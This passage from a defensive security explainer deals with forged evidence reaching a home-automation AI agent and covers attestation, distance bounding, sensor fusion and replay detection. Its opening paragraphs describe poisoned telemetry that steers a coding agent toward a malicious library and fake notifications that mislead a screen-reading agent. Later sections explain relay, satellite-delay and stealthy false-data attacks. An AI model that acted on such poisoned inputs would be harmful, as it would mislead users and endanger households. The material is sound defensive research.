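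False telemetry can also affect later users. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked before. An attacker reports failures for a secure library and successes for a malicious one. The agent then recommends the malicious library to other users, although the attacker has never sent it an instruction.

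Screenshots can also mislead an agent. The HearthNet manager that operates apps through an Android phone's touchscreen has to rely on what the screen displays. If an outsider sends a message that appears as a notification saying "Front door: resident recognised", a screenshot will capture it accurately. But the screenshot, even if signed, does not establish which app produced the notification or whether the claim is true.

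Tool output needs the same caution. If the root agent calls a weather service or searches the web, the reply may come from the right service over a secure connection and still contain text that someone else wrote.

### Where research is thin

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026. They classified each attack mainly by the first part of the system that the attacker corrupted, but also recorded the parts affected later, so one record can appear in several rows of the table. The table shows the categories closest to the evidence an agent uses, and includes action interfaces for comparison.

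| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | 29 | 20 |
| Signs, screens and other content in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Stored world state, location and the robot's own position | 4 | 8 |
| Context, memory and tool output | 2 | 2 |
| Messaging software, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between agents | 4 | 4 |
| Actions, code and tool interfaces | 29 | 46 |

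Half of the attack records involve sensors, while only two involve context, memory or tool output. Messaging and networks have the fewest defences relative to attacks, with one defence record for every three attack records. None of the survey's twelve categories is specific to sensor firmware, so the counts do not show how much work exists on attacks like the one on the LiDAR.

Defences outnumber attacks for stored world state, but this offers limited reassurance. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of these are counted as defences because they use the stored state to decide whether an action is safe. The guard at the front door is one example. Few studies examine how an attacker could falsify that state.

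According to the survey, the number of papers on an attack reflects researchers' attention, not the attack's likelihood. Researchers have little reason to write about stolen phones, but a burglar may well find it easier to steal one than to build a radio relay or tamper with a camera's firmware. Many of the papers are also recent preprints whose details may change, and assigning them to categories takes some judgement.

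## What sensor attestation proves and what it cannot

The owner can stop some of these forgeries by accepting a presence reading only if it comes with sensor attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that the reading is recent and came from a known device running approved software. Attestation works against invented messages, copied messages and altered firmware. It doesn't stop a thief who carries the resident's phone to the door.

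### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An attester is a device that produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with expected values and issues a result. A relying party uses the result to decide whether to act.

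At the front door, the resident's phone is the attester and the guard is the relying party. The verifier is a new program that could run on the home hub. The phone's manufacturer is both the endorser, which vouches that the phone keeps its signing key in protected hardware, and the reference-value provider, which publishes the fingerprints of approved software.

A separate verifier keeps the guard simple. Evidence varies by device and manufacturer, but the verifier can convert it into results in one format, signed with one key, so the guard only has to check that signature. But the verifier becomes part of the trusted computing base, since an attacker who controls it can approve any reading. It should therefore run on a different machine from the root agent.

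The manufacturer's endorsement does not show that a phone belongs to the resident. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. The household's verifier likewise needs its own list of keys, and the owner adds each family phone's key to it once.

### From start-up to a signed reply

A device measures software by computing a digest of it before running it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that starts in three stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each stage records its measurement where the next stage can't change it.

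If an attacker replaces the kernel, its digest changes. The new kernel can't report the old digest, because the bootloader recorded the true one before the kernel ran, and the signing key is in a part of the phone that the kernel doesn't control. No earlier stage measures the code in read-only memory, which is called a root of trust, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's endorsement of that code.

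An attested unlock could work as follows:

1. The manager proposes the unlock, and the verifier sends the phone a new random challenge.
2. The phone checks whether it is in radio contact with the front-door lock.
3. The protected part of the phone signs a message that contains the answer, the challenge and the start-up measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares each field with the value it expects.
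5. If everything matches, the verifier writes a signed presence result into the state store.
6. The guard checks the verifier's signature along with the seven conditions of its policy.

The last step requires a change to the guard and to the store, which at present has no room for a signature.

### One attested presence message

Let the message be m = (k, p, r, n, t, q, h), where the letters stand for the first seven fields in the table below. The phone uses its private key to sign all seven fields together.

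| Field | Example | Forgery that it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Device key, k | The resident's phone | A reading from a stranger's phone of the same model |
| Place, p | Front door | Reuse of a reading taken at the garage |
| Reading, r | In contact with the lock | A change from "no contact" to "contact" on the way |
| Challenge, n | A random number | A copy of an earlier message, or one that the phone signed in advance |
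| Time of reading, t | 18:42:07 | An old reading in a newly signed message |
| Counter, q | 5,183 | A second use of the same message |
| Firmware measurement, h | A digest of the start-up software | Firmware that someone altered before the phone started |
| Signature on all the fields | Valid for key k | An invented message, or one assembled from parts of several others |

Let K be the household's list of keys, n₀ the challenge that the verifier sent, q₀ the highest counter it has accepted from this phone, T the current time and H the set of approved measurements. The verifier accepts the message exactly when the signature is valid and

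k ∈ K ∧ p = front door ∧ r = contact ∧ n = n₀ ∧ q > q₀ ∧ 0 ≤ T − t < 30 s ∧ h ∈ H

holds. Dropping a field brings back the forgery in its row, although some of the protections overlap. The challenge alone stops most copies, for example, if the verifier never accepts the same challenge twice.

The counter can also reveal a stolen key. Suppose a thief copies the key out of the phone when the counter is at 5,182 and signs a message numbered 5,183. The phone's next message is also numbered 5,183, so the verifier rejects it. The resident can't get in with her phone, but the owner learns that a second device may be using her key.

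### Dating a reading

A challenge proves that the phone signed the message after the verifier sent the random number, but not when the phone took the reading. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may have produced a value long before signing it, and that the signer is responsible for checking that the value is still current. The approved software on the phone should therefore take a new reading after each challenge. If it does, the verifier can date the reading by its own clock. The safest time to record is when it sent the challenge, since the reading can't be older than that.

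The verifier could instead rely on the phone's timestamps, but then the phone's clock must be trustworthy. Canon (2026) notes this weakness in its system for proving where news photographs came from. The camera signs the date and time of capture but takes them from its internal clock, so Canon doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. The signature only protects them against later changes.

Some systems add a timestamp from an outside authority. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed records of where images and other media came from. According to C2PA (2025), a trusted timestamp shows that a file and its record existed at a certain moment. The file must have been made by then, but it could be much older. A challenge gives the earliest time someone could have signed the file. The front door needs a challenge, because an attacker could get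 a new timestamp for a month-old reading.

A household with many sensors might prefer epoch identifiers. A distributor sends all the devices the same new identifier at regular intervals, and each device includes the latest one in its messages. The verifier doesn't have to remember a separate challenge for each device, but a copied message can pass the freshness check for longer. If the identifier changes every ten seconds and the verifier also accepts the previous one, to allow for slow messages, a copy can pass for up to 20 seconds. The counter would still stop a message from being used twice, but not the first use of a message that the attacker had intercepted.

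### Genuine devices and false scenes

A valid message establishes that a particular device reported a particular reading. It does not establish that the reading is true, which is what the owner wants to know. C2PA makes the same distinction about its Content Credentials, the signed records that cameras and editing programs attach to files. A successful check shows that the record is intact and that its signer is on a trusted list, but not whether the information is "true".

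An attested door camera will still sign its recording if a burglar shows it a tablet playing a video of the resident. Sending the camera a new challenge only means that the burglar has to play the video after the challenge arrives.

Sony offers a partial answer for photographs and video. According to PetaPixel's *Sony's Camera Verify Website Now Supports Authenticated Video Sharing* (2026), Sony's verification site displays a depth map from the camera's sensor alongside the clip, as evidence that the camera filmed a real scene and not a flat screen. A door camera with the same feature could expose the tablet, but it would be less useful against a realistic mask, which also has depth. One of Sony's supported camcorders doesn't record depth at all, so a valid signature alone doesn't rule out a screen.

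### The Nikon certificates

A genuine camera can also sign an image that never passed through its lens. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack misused the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. He gave his certified camera a raw image file from a second Z6III that had no certificate, and the certified camera signed the result.

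That image was a photograph of a screenshot. Horshack then did without a photograph, as he describes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. He took an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a file from the uncertified camera. The certified camera signed the image, although the colours were wrong because his conversion program was unfinished.

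The certified camera's official firmware mistakenly signed image data from a file as if the camera had just captured it. Horshack didn't steal a key or alter the firmware, and a start-up measurement would have matched the manufacturer's value. A measurement identifies the software that is running, but it can't establish that the software is free of mistakes. A presence app on the resident's phone would have the same flaw if it accepted a reading from another app and signed it as its own.

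PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) suggests that Nikon could fix the flaw by stopping the camera from signing anything made in multiple-exposure mode. Nikon first suspended the service. In an email reproduced by Nikon Rumors, it told customers that it had confirmed the problem on 4 September and would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Photographs with those certificates could no longer serve as proof of provenance, even if the photographer had never used the flaw.

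PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the suspension prevented new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's service. Nikon's manual, *New Setup Menu Item*, confirms that an unconnected camera continues to display a revoked certificate as valid.

Tools for verifying photographs made this worse, because at the time they didn't check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced them to check, his images failed, as they should have. Nikon had no control over those settings.

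Revocation is simpler at the front door because the household has only one verifier. The owner can delete a lost phone's key from the verifier's list, and the next message from that phone fails even if the phone has been offline for a month. But the owner has to notice that the phone is missing, and any presence result already in the store remains usable until it is 30 seconds old.

### Distance bounding

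A relayed reply passes the lock's checks on every field in the attested message, because the resident's own phone signed it. To detect the relay, the lock has to measure how far the signal travelled.

In distance bounding, the lock sends a challenge and times the reply. It then calculates

d = c(t_round − t_reply)/2

where c is the speed of light, t_round is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply, and t_reply is the time the phone takes to respond. The lock halves the result because the signal makes the trip twice.

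Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of round-trip travel adds 15 centimetres to the distance. If the lock's limit is 2 metres, the signal may spend about 13 nanoseconds travelling. A signal to and from a phone 30 metres away spends about 200. If the phone takes exactly 1,000 nanoseconds to reply, the lock accepts a total of up to 1,013 nanoseconds, but the exchange with the distant phone takes at least 1,200. An attacker's relay adds further delay through its electronics, and amplifying the radio signal doesn't make it travel faster than light.

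This works only if nobody can produce the right reply early. In a simple design, the lock sends one random bit at a time and the phone must answer each with a bit that depends on it. An attacker at the door who guesses each answer has a one-in-two chance of being right in each round, and so a 2⁻ⁿ chance of getting all n rounds right, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. The attacker could also send made-up challenges to the phone beforehand and collect its answers. To detect this, the phone signs the bits it received, and the lock compares them with the bits it sent.

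Errors in the reply time also affect the measured distance. If the phone takes a millisecond to respond and its clock runs ten parts in a million faster or slower than the lock's, the timing error is 10 nanoseconds, which changes the measured distance by 1.5 metres. Shortening the reply time or correcting for the difference between the clocks reduces this error. A phone under an attacker's control could appear to be 2 metres away instead of 30 by reporting a reply time 187 nanoseconds longer than the real one. In an ordinary relay attack the phone is uncompromised, and the firmware measurement gives some assurance that it remains so.

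The lock makes this measurement, so it must also attest to the result. Its message needs the same fields as the phone's, with a reading such as "resident's phone, 1.4 metres".

The phone's distance from the lock does not show who is holding it. A thief standing at the door with the phone would also be within the 2-metre limit. That limit covers part of the hallway too, so if the resident leaves her phone on a shelf just inside the door, the lock can correctly measure it as within range all night while she sleeps. A deliberate action, such as unlocking the phone and tapping a button, would be better evidence that she wants the door open.

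### Ultra-wideband radio and smart locks

In Bluetooth's basic mode, a symbol lasts about a microsecond, during which light travels 300 metres. Ultra-wideband radio uses pulses a couple of nanoseconds long, so a receiver can time their arrival much more precisely.

Reflections are the main weakness of measuring a phone's distance from a lock by timing pulses. A pulse reaches the lock directly and also by bouncing off walls and cars. The direct copy arrives first but may be fainter than the others, so the receiver searches for the earliest copy, even if it is faint. An attacker can transmit interference that the receiver mistakes for an early arrival, which makes the phone seem closer than it is.

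Newer designs send pulses in an unpredictable sequence, so an attacker can't transmit the right ones in advance. But the receiver still needs a threshold for how closely a faint signal must match the expected sequence. A lenient threshold can let interference pass, while a strict one may keep the door locked when the resident's phone is in her back pocket and her body blocks the direct path. A manufacturer might handle such failures by falling back on Bluetooth signal strength, but an attacker could then jam the ultra-wideband signal and use an ordinary relay.

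Lock makers can follow the standards and still measure distance in different ways. Aliro, the Connectivity Standards Alliance's specification for phone keys, covers near-field communication (tapping the phone on the lock), Bluetooth and ultra-wideband, but a lock can support Aliro without ultra-wideband. Bluetooth's newer ranging feature, Channel Sounding, can combine phase measurements with round-trip timing. The timing matters because Staat and colleagues showed that a relay can manipulate phase. A buyer in 2026 therefore has to find out how a particular lock measures distance and what it does when the measurement fails.

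### Authenticated satellite signals

Some smart homes use a phone's satellite position to decide whether its owner has come home. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, lets receivers check that the data in its signals is genuine. The service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, or OSNMA.

The satellites broadcast their data with short authentication codes and later reveal the secret key that produced the codes. The receiver stores the data until the key arrives, then checks the codes and confirms that the key belongs to a chain that starts from a signed value. An attacker can't forge valid data before the key is public. The receiver needs its own roughly accurate clock, because if that clock is far enough behind, the receiver may accept data that an attacker forged after the key was released.

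OSNMA authenticates the content of the message, but a receiver works out its position from the message's arrival time. If satellite i is at position sᵢ, the receiver at x measures

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + cb

where b is the error in its clock. With signals from at least four satellites, it can solve for x and b together. Now suppose an attacker puts an antenna at position a, near the resident's house, and rebroadcasts the signals to her phone at the office with a total delay of τ. The phone measures

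ρᵢ = |sᵢ − a| + c(b + τ)

and calculates that it is at a, with a clock error of b + τ. Every authentication code is still valid, because the attacker hasn't changed any data.

The delay shows up only as a clock error. If the office is 10 kilometres away, the signal takes at least 33 microseconds to arrive. A receiver with an accurate clock of its own could notice this delay, but a phone that sets its clock over the internet may be off by thousands of microseconds. A more skilled attacker could separate the satellites' signals and delay each one differently. A delay of 100 nanoseconds adds 30 metres to the apparent distance from one satellite, so the attacker could change the calculated position without moving the antenna.

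To use either method, the attacker has to make the phone pick up the false signal instead of the real one. OSNMA still removes the easier option of making up the satellite data. But even a correct position wouldn't show whether the phone was on the front step or in the kitchen, so the lock would still need a short-range measurement.

### Old devices and weak links

Many household sensors have no signing key. An ordinary door button only closes a circuit, so the home hub has to report the press. Birkholz and colleagues allow for such cases but note that whoever receives unsigned evidence over a trusted connection takes responsibility for its authenticity and freshness. The hub could sign the report, but someone who cut into the button's wiring could still fake a press.

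The front-door policy accepts any one of its three sources, so adding attestation to the phone alone doesn't make the door harder to open. The owner also has to replace the button, stop accepting it, or require a second source with it.

Hallyburton and Pajic, who put a Trojan in a LiDAR, point out that a vehicle's main computer may verify its software at start-up while its sensors do not. Even when a manufacturer signs a sensor's firmware, the signature often doesn't cover calibration tables and settings that affect the output. For example, an attacker might lower the similarity score at which the door camera recognises a face. The camera would then match strangers to known faces, but the firmware's digest would stay the same.

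### Stolen keys and later compromise

An attacker who extracts a device's key can use it on any computer to sign any reading. Birkholz and colleagues describe several levels of protection for such keys. A basic device relies on its operating system to keep programs apart. A better one stores the key in a restricted environment that only security software can use. The strongest devices use special hardware to resist attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or try to deduce the key from its power use and radio emissions. For a very simple device, such as a Bluetooth speaker, a sturdy case may be the only barrier.

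The key can leak before the device is sold. If the factory generates keys on a separate machine and copies them over, it has to protect that machine and every step of the transfer. A device that generates its own key avoids the copying, but the manufacturer still has to check that the public key it endorses is the device's and not an attacker's substitute. Giving each device its own key limits the damage, because a thief who extracts the key from one camera can impersonate only that camera.

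Start-up measurement also cannot detect changes made after the software starts. If an attacker exploits a bug in the running camera software, the stored measurement still describes the software as it was at start-up. Frequent restarts would remove attacks that exist only in memory, but the attacker could use the same bug to get back in. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend attesting a sensor's code while it runs, which they expect would make an attack like theirs harder, but they say this is not yet standard for sensors.

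Updates cause a different problem because each new version has a new digest, and the verifier rejects the phone until that digest is among its approved values. If the verifier keeps accepting old versions to avoid lockouts, an attacker can reinstall one with a known flaw. A common format for distributing approved values would help, but IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed the proposed format as a draft in early 2026.

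### Costs and privacy

Signing readings takes little work for a door that opens a few times a day, but the effect of frequent signing can be noticeable. Nikon warns in the Z6III manual that the camera's memory buffer may hold less during bursts of signed photographs, and that the frame rate takes time to recover after it drops, but gives no figures. Birkholz and colleagues note that producing evidence can take a substantial share of a battery-powered sensor's energy budget. The owner could save power by reusing results for several minutes, but would have to accept older readings.

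Manufacturers may charge to let a camera sign its files. Canon requires paid activation, and Sony's licence costs customers in the United States $24.99 a year, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. These prices are for photographers, so they are only a rough guide to what a household would pay.

Attestation also gives the door another way to fail. If the verifier crashes or the phone can't reach it, no presence result arrives and the guard refuses the unlock. Running the verifier at home avoids depending on an internet connection, and the resident can use a metal key kept at a neighbour's house if the verifier is still unavailable.

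The evidence itself can be sensitive. A firmware version can help an attacker choose a known flaw, and a series of signed presence messages records when the resident comes home. Birkholz and colleagues describe anonymous attestation, in which a device proves that it belongs to a large group without revealing which member it is. This suits a service that only needs to check that a phone is genuine, but the front door's verifier has to identify each phone to keep a counter for it and to remove the stolen one. A household can protect its privacy more simply by keeping the evidence on a verifier inside the house and deleting what it no longer needs.

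## Cross-checking sensors against each other and against physics

An attested reading can still be false, but the owner may catch it if it contradicts another sensor or is physically impossible. For example, if the resident's phone is detected at her office and then, 40 seconds later, at her front door 10 kilometres away, it would have had to travel at 250 metres per second.

The owner needs a comparator for such checks. This small deterministic program sits between the sensors and the state store. It collects the signed readings, compares them and writes a single presence result for the guard. Like the verifier, it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

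### Interval fusion

No sensor measures position exactly, so the comparator can treat each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. Keith Marzullo devised a method for combining n intervals when at most f of the sensors are faulty. It finds every point that lies in at least n − f of the intervals and returns the smallest interval containing them all. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) notes that the result always contains the true value if at most f sensors are faulty. This is because at least n − f sensors are working, and the true value lies in all of their intervals.

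Suppose a path runs 22 metres from the garden gate to the front door, and the resident is near the gate, talking to a neighbour. Three sensors each estimate her distance from the gate as an interval: a camera at the gate, a camera at the door, and the lock, which uses her phone's Bluetooth signal to judge how close the phone is. The comparator allows for one faulty sensor, so it treats a point as a possible position if it lies in at least two of the intervals.

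| Case | Lock | Door camera | Gate camera | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A burglar relays the phone's signal | [20, 22] | [0, 2] | [1, 3] | [1, 2] |
| An accomplice also shows the door camera a video of the resident | [20, 22] | [21, 23] | [1, 3] | [21, 22] |

With only the relay, the comparator correctly places the resident near the gate and the door stays shut. Adding the video produces a second false interval that overlaps the first, so the comparator places her on the doorstep and discards the only true reading. This mistake can't be detected from the intervals alone, because the sensors would report the same three if she were at the door and the gate camera had failed.

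A single faulty sensor can influence the result. If the lock had reported [0, 22] during the relay attack, its interval would have overlapped both of the others, and the result would have grown from [1, 2] to [0, 3]. The guard should require the whole interval to lie close to the door, because a faulty sensor can stretch one end of it.

Small changes in the intervals can also change the result of Marzullo's method sharply. The intervals [0, 2], [2, 4] and [4, 6] give [2, 4], but if the middle one starts a centimetre later, the result shrinks to the single point 4. Schmid and Schossmaier's alternative avoids this jump by taking the (f + 1)th largest left end and the (f + 1)th smallest right end. During the relay attack it gives [1, 3], which is less precise than Marzullo's [1, 2]. It doesn't help against the pair of false sensors, where it gives [20, 22].

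If the three sensors report the intervals [1, 3], [10, 12] and [20, 22], no two overlap, so at least two sensors must be wrong. The comparator can then report only that the sensors disagree.

*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) applies a similar idea to sensors that report single numbers. With N sensors, of which at most q are under attack, the program averages the readings of every possible group of N − q sensors and picks the group whose largest deviation from its average is smallest. If ordinary noise never exceeds ν, the readings in any group of unattacked sensors are all within 2ν of their average, so those in the chosen group are too. The chosen group contains at least one unattacked sensor if N − 2q ≥ 1. That sensor's reading is within ν of the truth, so the group's average is within 3ν of the truth. The paper suggests adding redundant sensors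 for this purpose where security is critical.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

In the garden, every sensor estimates the same thing. In most machines, each sensor measures only part of what the controller needs to know, such as speed or direction. Control engineers describe such a machine with two equations:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)

Here x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed, u is the command it receives, and y is the list of sensor readings. A and B describe how the machine moves, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attacker adds an error a to the readings, which is zero for sensors that are not attacked and can be anything for the others. The system is observable if unaltered readings over time are consistent with only one state.

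*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that a program can always recover the state despite s attacked sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) had already given an equivalent condition. Both results assume noiseless readings and an attacker who controls the same set of sensors throughout.

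The number is 2s because two explanations of the same readings can each assume that a different set of s sensors is spoofed. Suppose that the states x and x′ both fit the readings. The sensors outside both sets are assumed to be accurate in either case, so they must give the same readings for x as for x′. If their readings would differ between the two states, x and x′ cannot both fit, and only one explanation remains.

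Suppose that only 2s sensors give different readings in states x and x′. The attacker splits them into two halves. If the true state is x, the attacker makes the first half report x′. If the true state is x′, the attacker makes the second half report x. The readings are identical in both cases, so no program can use them to determine which state is real.

Three sensors that all measure position can tolerate an attack on one of them, because one sensor remains after removing any two. Tolerating attacks on two sensors takes five.

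Adding sensors helps only if they measure the right quantity. For example, a cart might have one position sensor and four speed sensors. The speed sensors alone show how far the cart has travelled but not where it started, so an attacker who controls only the position sensor can add 10 metres to every position reading, and the readings will still be consistent with the measured speeds.

Fawzi and colleagues show that no system can tolerate attacks on half or more of its sensors, and that almost all systems can tolerate attacks on any number below half. But "almost all" refers to systems whose matrices have arbitrary entries. Engineers build machines from sensors that each measure one or two quantities, which fills C with exact zeros and makes exceptions like the cart common. Once the program has as many rounds of readings as the state has variables, further rounds don't increase the number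 of attacked sensors it can tolerate.

*Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) proves that checking the condition is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large system. But a household with four sensors has only six pairs to remove, which a program can check immediately. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the condition to nonlinear machines, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) uses it to build detectors that cope with noise.

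A door lock needs less redundancy because it can refuse to open when the readings conflict, without working out which sensor is false. By the same argument, detecting s false sensors requires the system to stay observable after the removal of any s sensors, instead of any 2s. Two position sensors are therefore enough to detect one false one. A policy that requires both the phone and the camera relies on this, but one broken sensor locks the resident out.

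### Prediction and residuals

A program can also compare a sensor with the laws of motion. If a robot was at the gate a second ago and its motors received a command to move forward half a metre, the next reading should put it about half a metre along the path. A residual test works in four steps:

1. Predict the next reading, ŷ(t), from the previous state and the command.
2. Compare it with the actual reading to get the residual, r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t).
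3. Accumulate the error with S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + |r(t)| − b), where b is an allowance for ordinary noise.
4. Raise an alarm if S(t) exceeds a threshold τ.

Engineers call this accumulation CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In the table, the sum starts at zero, with b = 0.5 metres and τ = 2 metres.

| Reading | Residual (m) | Accumulated error S (m) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | No |
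| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | No |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | No |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | Yes |

A simpler test for any single residual above 1.5 metres would have missed this attack. Lower values of b and τ catch smaller errors sooner but cause more false alarms.

An attacker who knows b can keep each residual from exceeding it. If every residual is exactly 0.5 metres, S never rises above zero. If the program also starts each prediction from the previous reading, the errors add up, and 40 readings can move the robot's apparent position by 20 metres. Avoiding detection this way slows the attack, which gives the owner more time to notice it.

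Prediction is less effective for people than for robots, because the comparator has no data on where the resident intends to walk. It can rule out the 40-second trip home from the office but not a false journey home at a normal speed, although the attacker would have to start faking that journey half an hour earlier.

### A robot and a phone

Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, tested this approach on a small two-wheeled robot with wheel sensors, a LiDAR and an indoor positioning system. The detector ran several calculations in parallel, each treating some sensors as correct and testing the rest, and kept the one that best fitted the robot's expected motion. It used a statistical test on the estimated error instead of CUSUM, and raised a sensor alarm only after two positive results in a row, so a single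 bump in the floor did not set it off.

The researchers ran 11 attack scenarios and nine trips without an attack. Some attacks shifted the reported position by 7 or 10 centimetres, and others altered the wheel readings, blocked the LiDAR or jammed a wheel. The detector identified the target in all 11 scenarios. It raised a false alarm or identified the wrong part as the target in 0.86% of the moments it evaluated, and missed an attack in 0.97%. The average detection delay was 0.35 seconds for attacks on sensors and 0.61 seconds for attacks on the wheels. Most errors came from the detector's short waiting period, for example when an attack started or stopped.

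These rates probably overstate the detector's performance, because Guo and colleagues chose its settings using the same 20 runs. The robot also moved at only about 5 centimetres per second in a small arena. The detector missed position shifts of less than 2 centimetres, which mattered little for this robot but could matter for one that handles medical instruments.

In three scenarios, the detector worked with two false sensors out of three, an apparent exception to the rule that fewer than half may be false. It could also use the robot's motion model and the commands it had received, and the two false sensors gave inconsistent readings. Guo and colleagues accept that a carefully coordinated attack could make the detector identify the wrong sensor as false, but they expect it to raise an alarm as long as one sensor is uncompromised. The detector also has to trust the planner that issues the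 commands.

Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2019), in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, compared two sensors inside a phone. A gyroscope measures how fast the phone is turning, and a magnetometer measures the magnetic field around it. If ω is the phone's rate of turn and B is a steady magnetic field as the phone measures it, then

dB/dt = −ω × B

where × is the vector cross product. When the phone turns, the field appears to turn the other way at the same rate. If sound waves make the gyroscope report a turn that never happened, the two sides no longer match. The detector raised an alarm when the mismatch was above a threshold for at least 80% of a short window.

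In live tests, the detector was right 96.98–99.04% of the time on two Android phones, depending on the phone and window length, and 95.7% of the time on a small connected sensor board. With a one-second window, it took about a second to produce a result. On data recorded from an iPhone, the same method was right only 74.4% of the time, so it doesn't transfer automatically to new hardware.

Tharayil and colleagues give a single accuracy figure for each live test, which combines missed attacks with false alarms. False alarms matter a great deal to an owner. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate that checked every second would raise 36 false alarms an hour. If it checked only when someone asked to open the door, four times a day, it would wrongly refuse about once every 25 days. Over ten years there would be 146 wrongful refusals and perhaps one real attack. By the time that attack came, the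 resident might well have stopped taking the alarms seriously.

### False data that leaves no residual

Accumulating errors can't help if the attack produces no error. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found such a blind spot in the software that grid operators use to work out the state of a network from its meters. Let

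z = Hx + e

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the state of the grid, H describes how each meter depends on the state, and e is noise. The software chooses the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then checks whether the residual z − Hx̂ is small.

Suppose the attacker picks any change of state c and adds Hc to the readings. These are the changes the meters would have shown if the state really had moved by c. The best estimate therefore becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

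(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the same as before. The estimate is wrong by c, and the test passes or fails just as it would have without the attack. A lower threshold makes no difference.

In the garden, the attacker adds the same distance to every sensor's reading. Readings of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 metres become 21.4, 21.5 and 21.6. The sensors still agree to within 20 centimetres, but the resident now appears to be at the front door.

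The attacker has to know H and control every sensor that c would affect. If three sensors all measure position, the attacker has to control all three. In a power grid, each meter's reading depends on only a few parts of the network, so a local change may affect only a few meters. A change in the cart's starting point affects only its position sensor, so the attacker has to control only that one.

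If the attacker can't alter one sensor that measures position directly, any false shift in position will conflict with that sensor's reading. An owner who can afford to protect only one sensor well should therefore choose one that responds to every change that matters at the door.

### Replayed readings and physical watermarks

An attacker doesn't need to know H to replay old readings. A machine holding a steady position produces nearly the same readings every minute, so the attacker can record an hour of normal operation and play it back while tampering with the machine. The replayed readings differ from the expected value only by ordinary noise, so they pass a residual test. Signed timestamps and challenges stop replay over the network, but not if the attacker feeds the recording into the sensor itself.

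To counter replay attacks, Mo and Sinopoli proposed in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009) that the controller add a small secret random signal to its commands. The sensors should then show the machine responding to that signal, while a replayed recording shows the response to an old one. Engineers now call the added signal a physical watermark.

A simple robot that tries to stay at position zero shows how it works. Each second, it moves according to

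x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where w is random disturbance. The controller reads the position and sends the command u(t) = −x(t) + Δ(t), where Δ is the secret signal. The next position is therefore Δ(t) + w(t), and since the controller knows Δ(t), its residual is only w(t). During a replay, the sensor shows Δ′ + w′ from an earlier time. The residual becomes Δ′ + w′ − Δ(t), which varies more because it contains two unrelated secret signals.

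The watermark makes the robot less steady because it is designed to move the robot away from zero. The table assumes w has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres.

| Standard deviation of the watermark | Typical position error in normal use | Variance of the residual during a replay |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 2.0 cm | Same as normal |
| 1 cm | 2.2 cm | 1.5 times normal |
| 2 cm | 2.8 cm | 3 times normal |

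The larger watermark reveals a replay much sooner but increases the robot's normal error by 41%. That increase may be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner but not for a surgical robot.

The signal must also stay secret, because an attacker who can read the commands can calculate the correct response and add it to the recording. A watermark also does not stop someone who adds a constant error to live readings, because those readings still contain the correct response.

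A door doesn't move, but the comparator can change something else that the camera should see. It could flash the porch light in a random pattern and check for the same pattern on the visitor's face. A video recorded last week wouldn't show it. An attacker might watch the light and adjust the video as it plays, so the pattern would have to change too quickly for the attacker to keep up. Tharayil and colleagues mention a similar physical challenge for active sensors, and say that other researchers later found a way to bypass it.

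*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) describes a method that chooses the disturbance deliberately instead of at random. The method uses trusted sensors to work out the range of readings that would be normal, and also works out the range to expect under each possible attack. These ranges may overlap, which lets a stealthy attack go undetected, so the controller plans small extra movements that push them apart. Once the ranges no longer overlap, the readings can fit only one of them, and the controller is certain to detect the attack.

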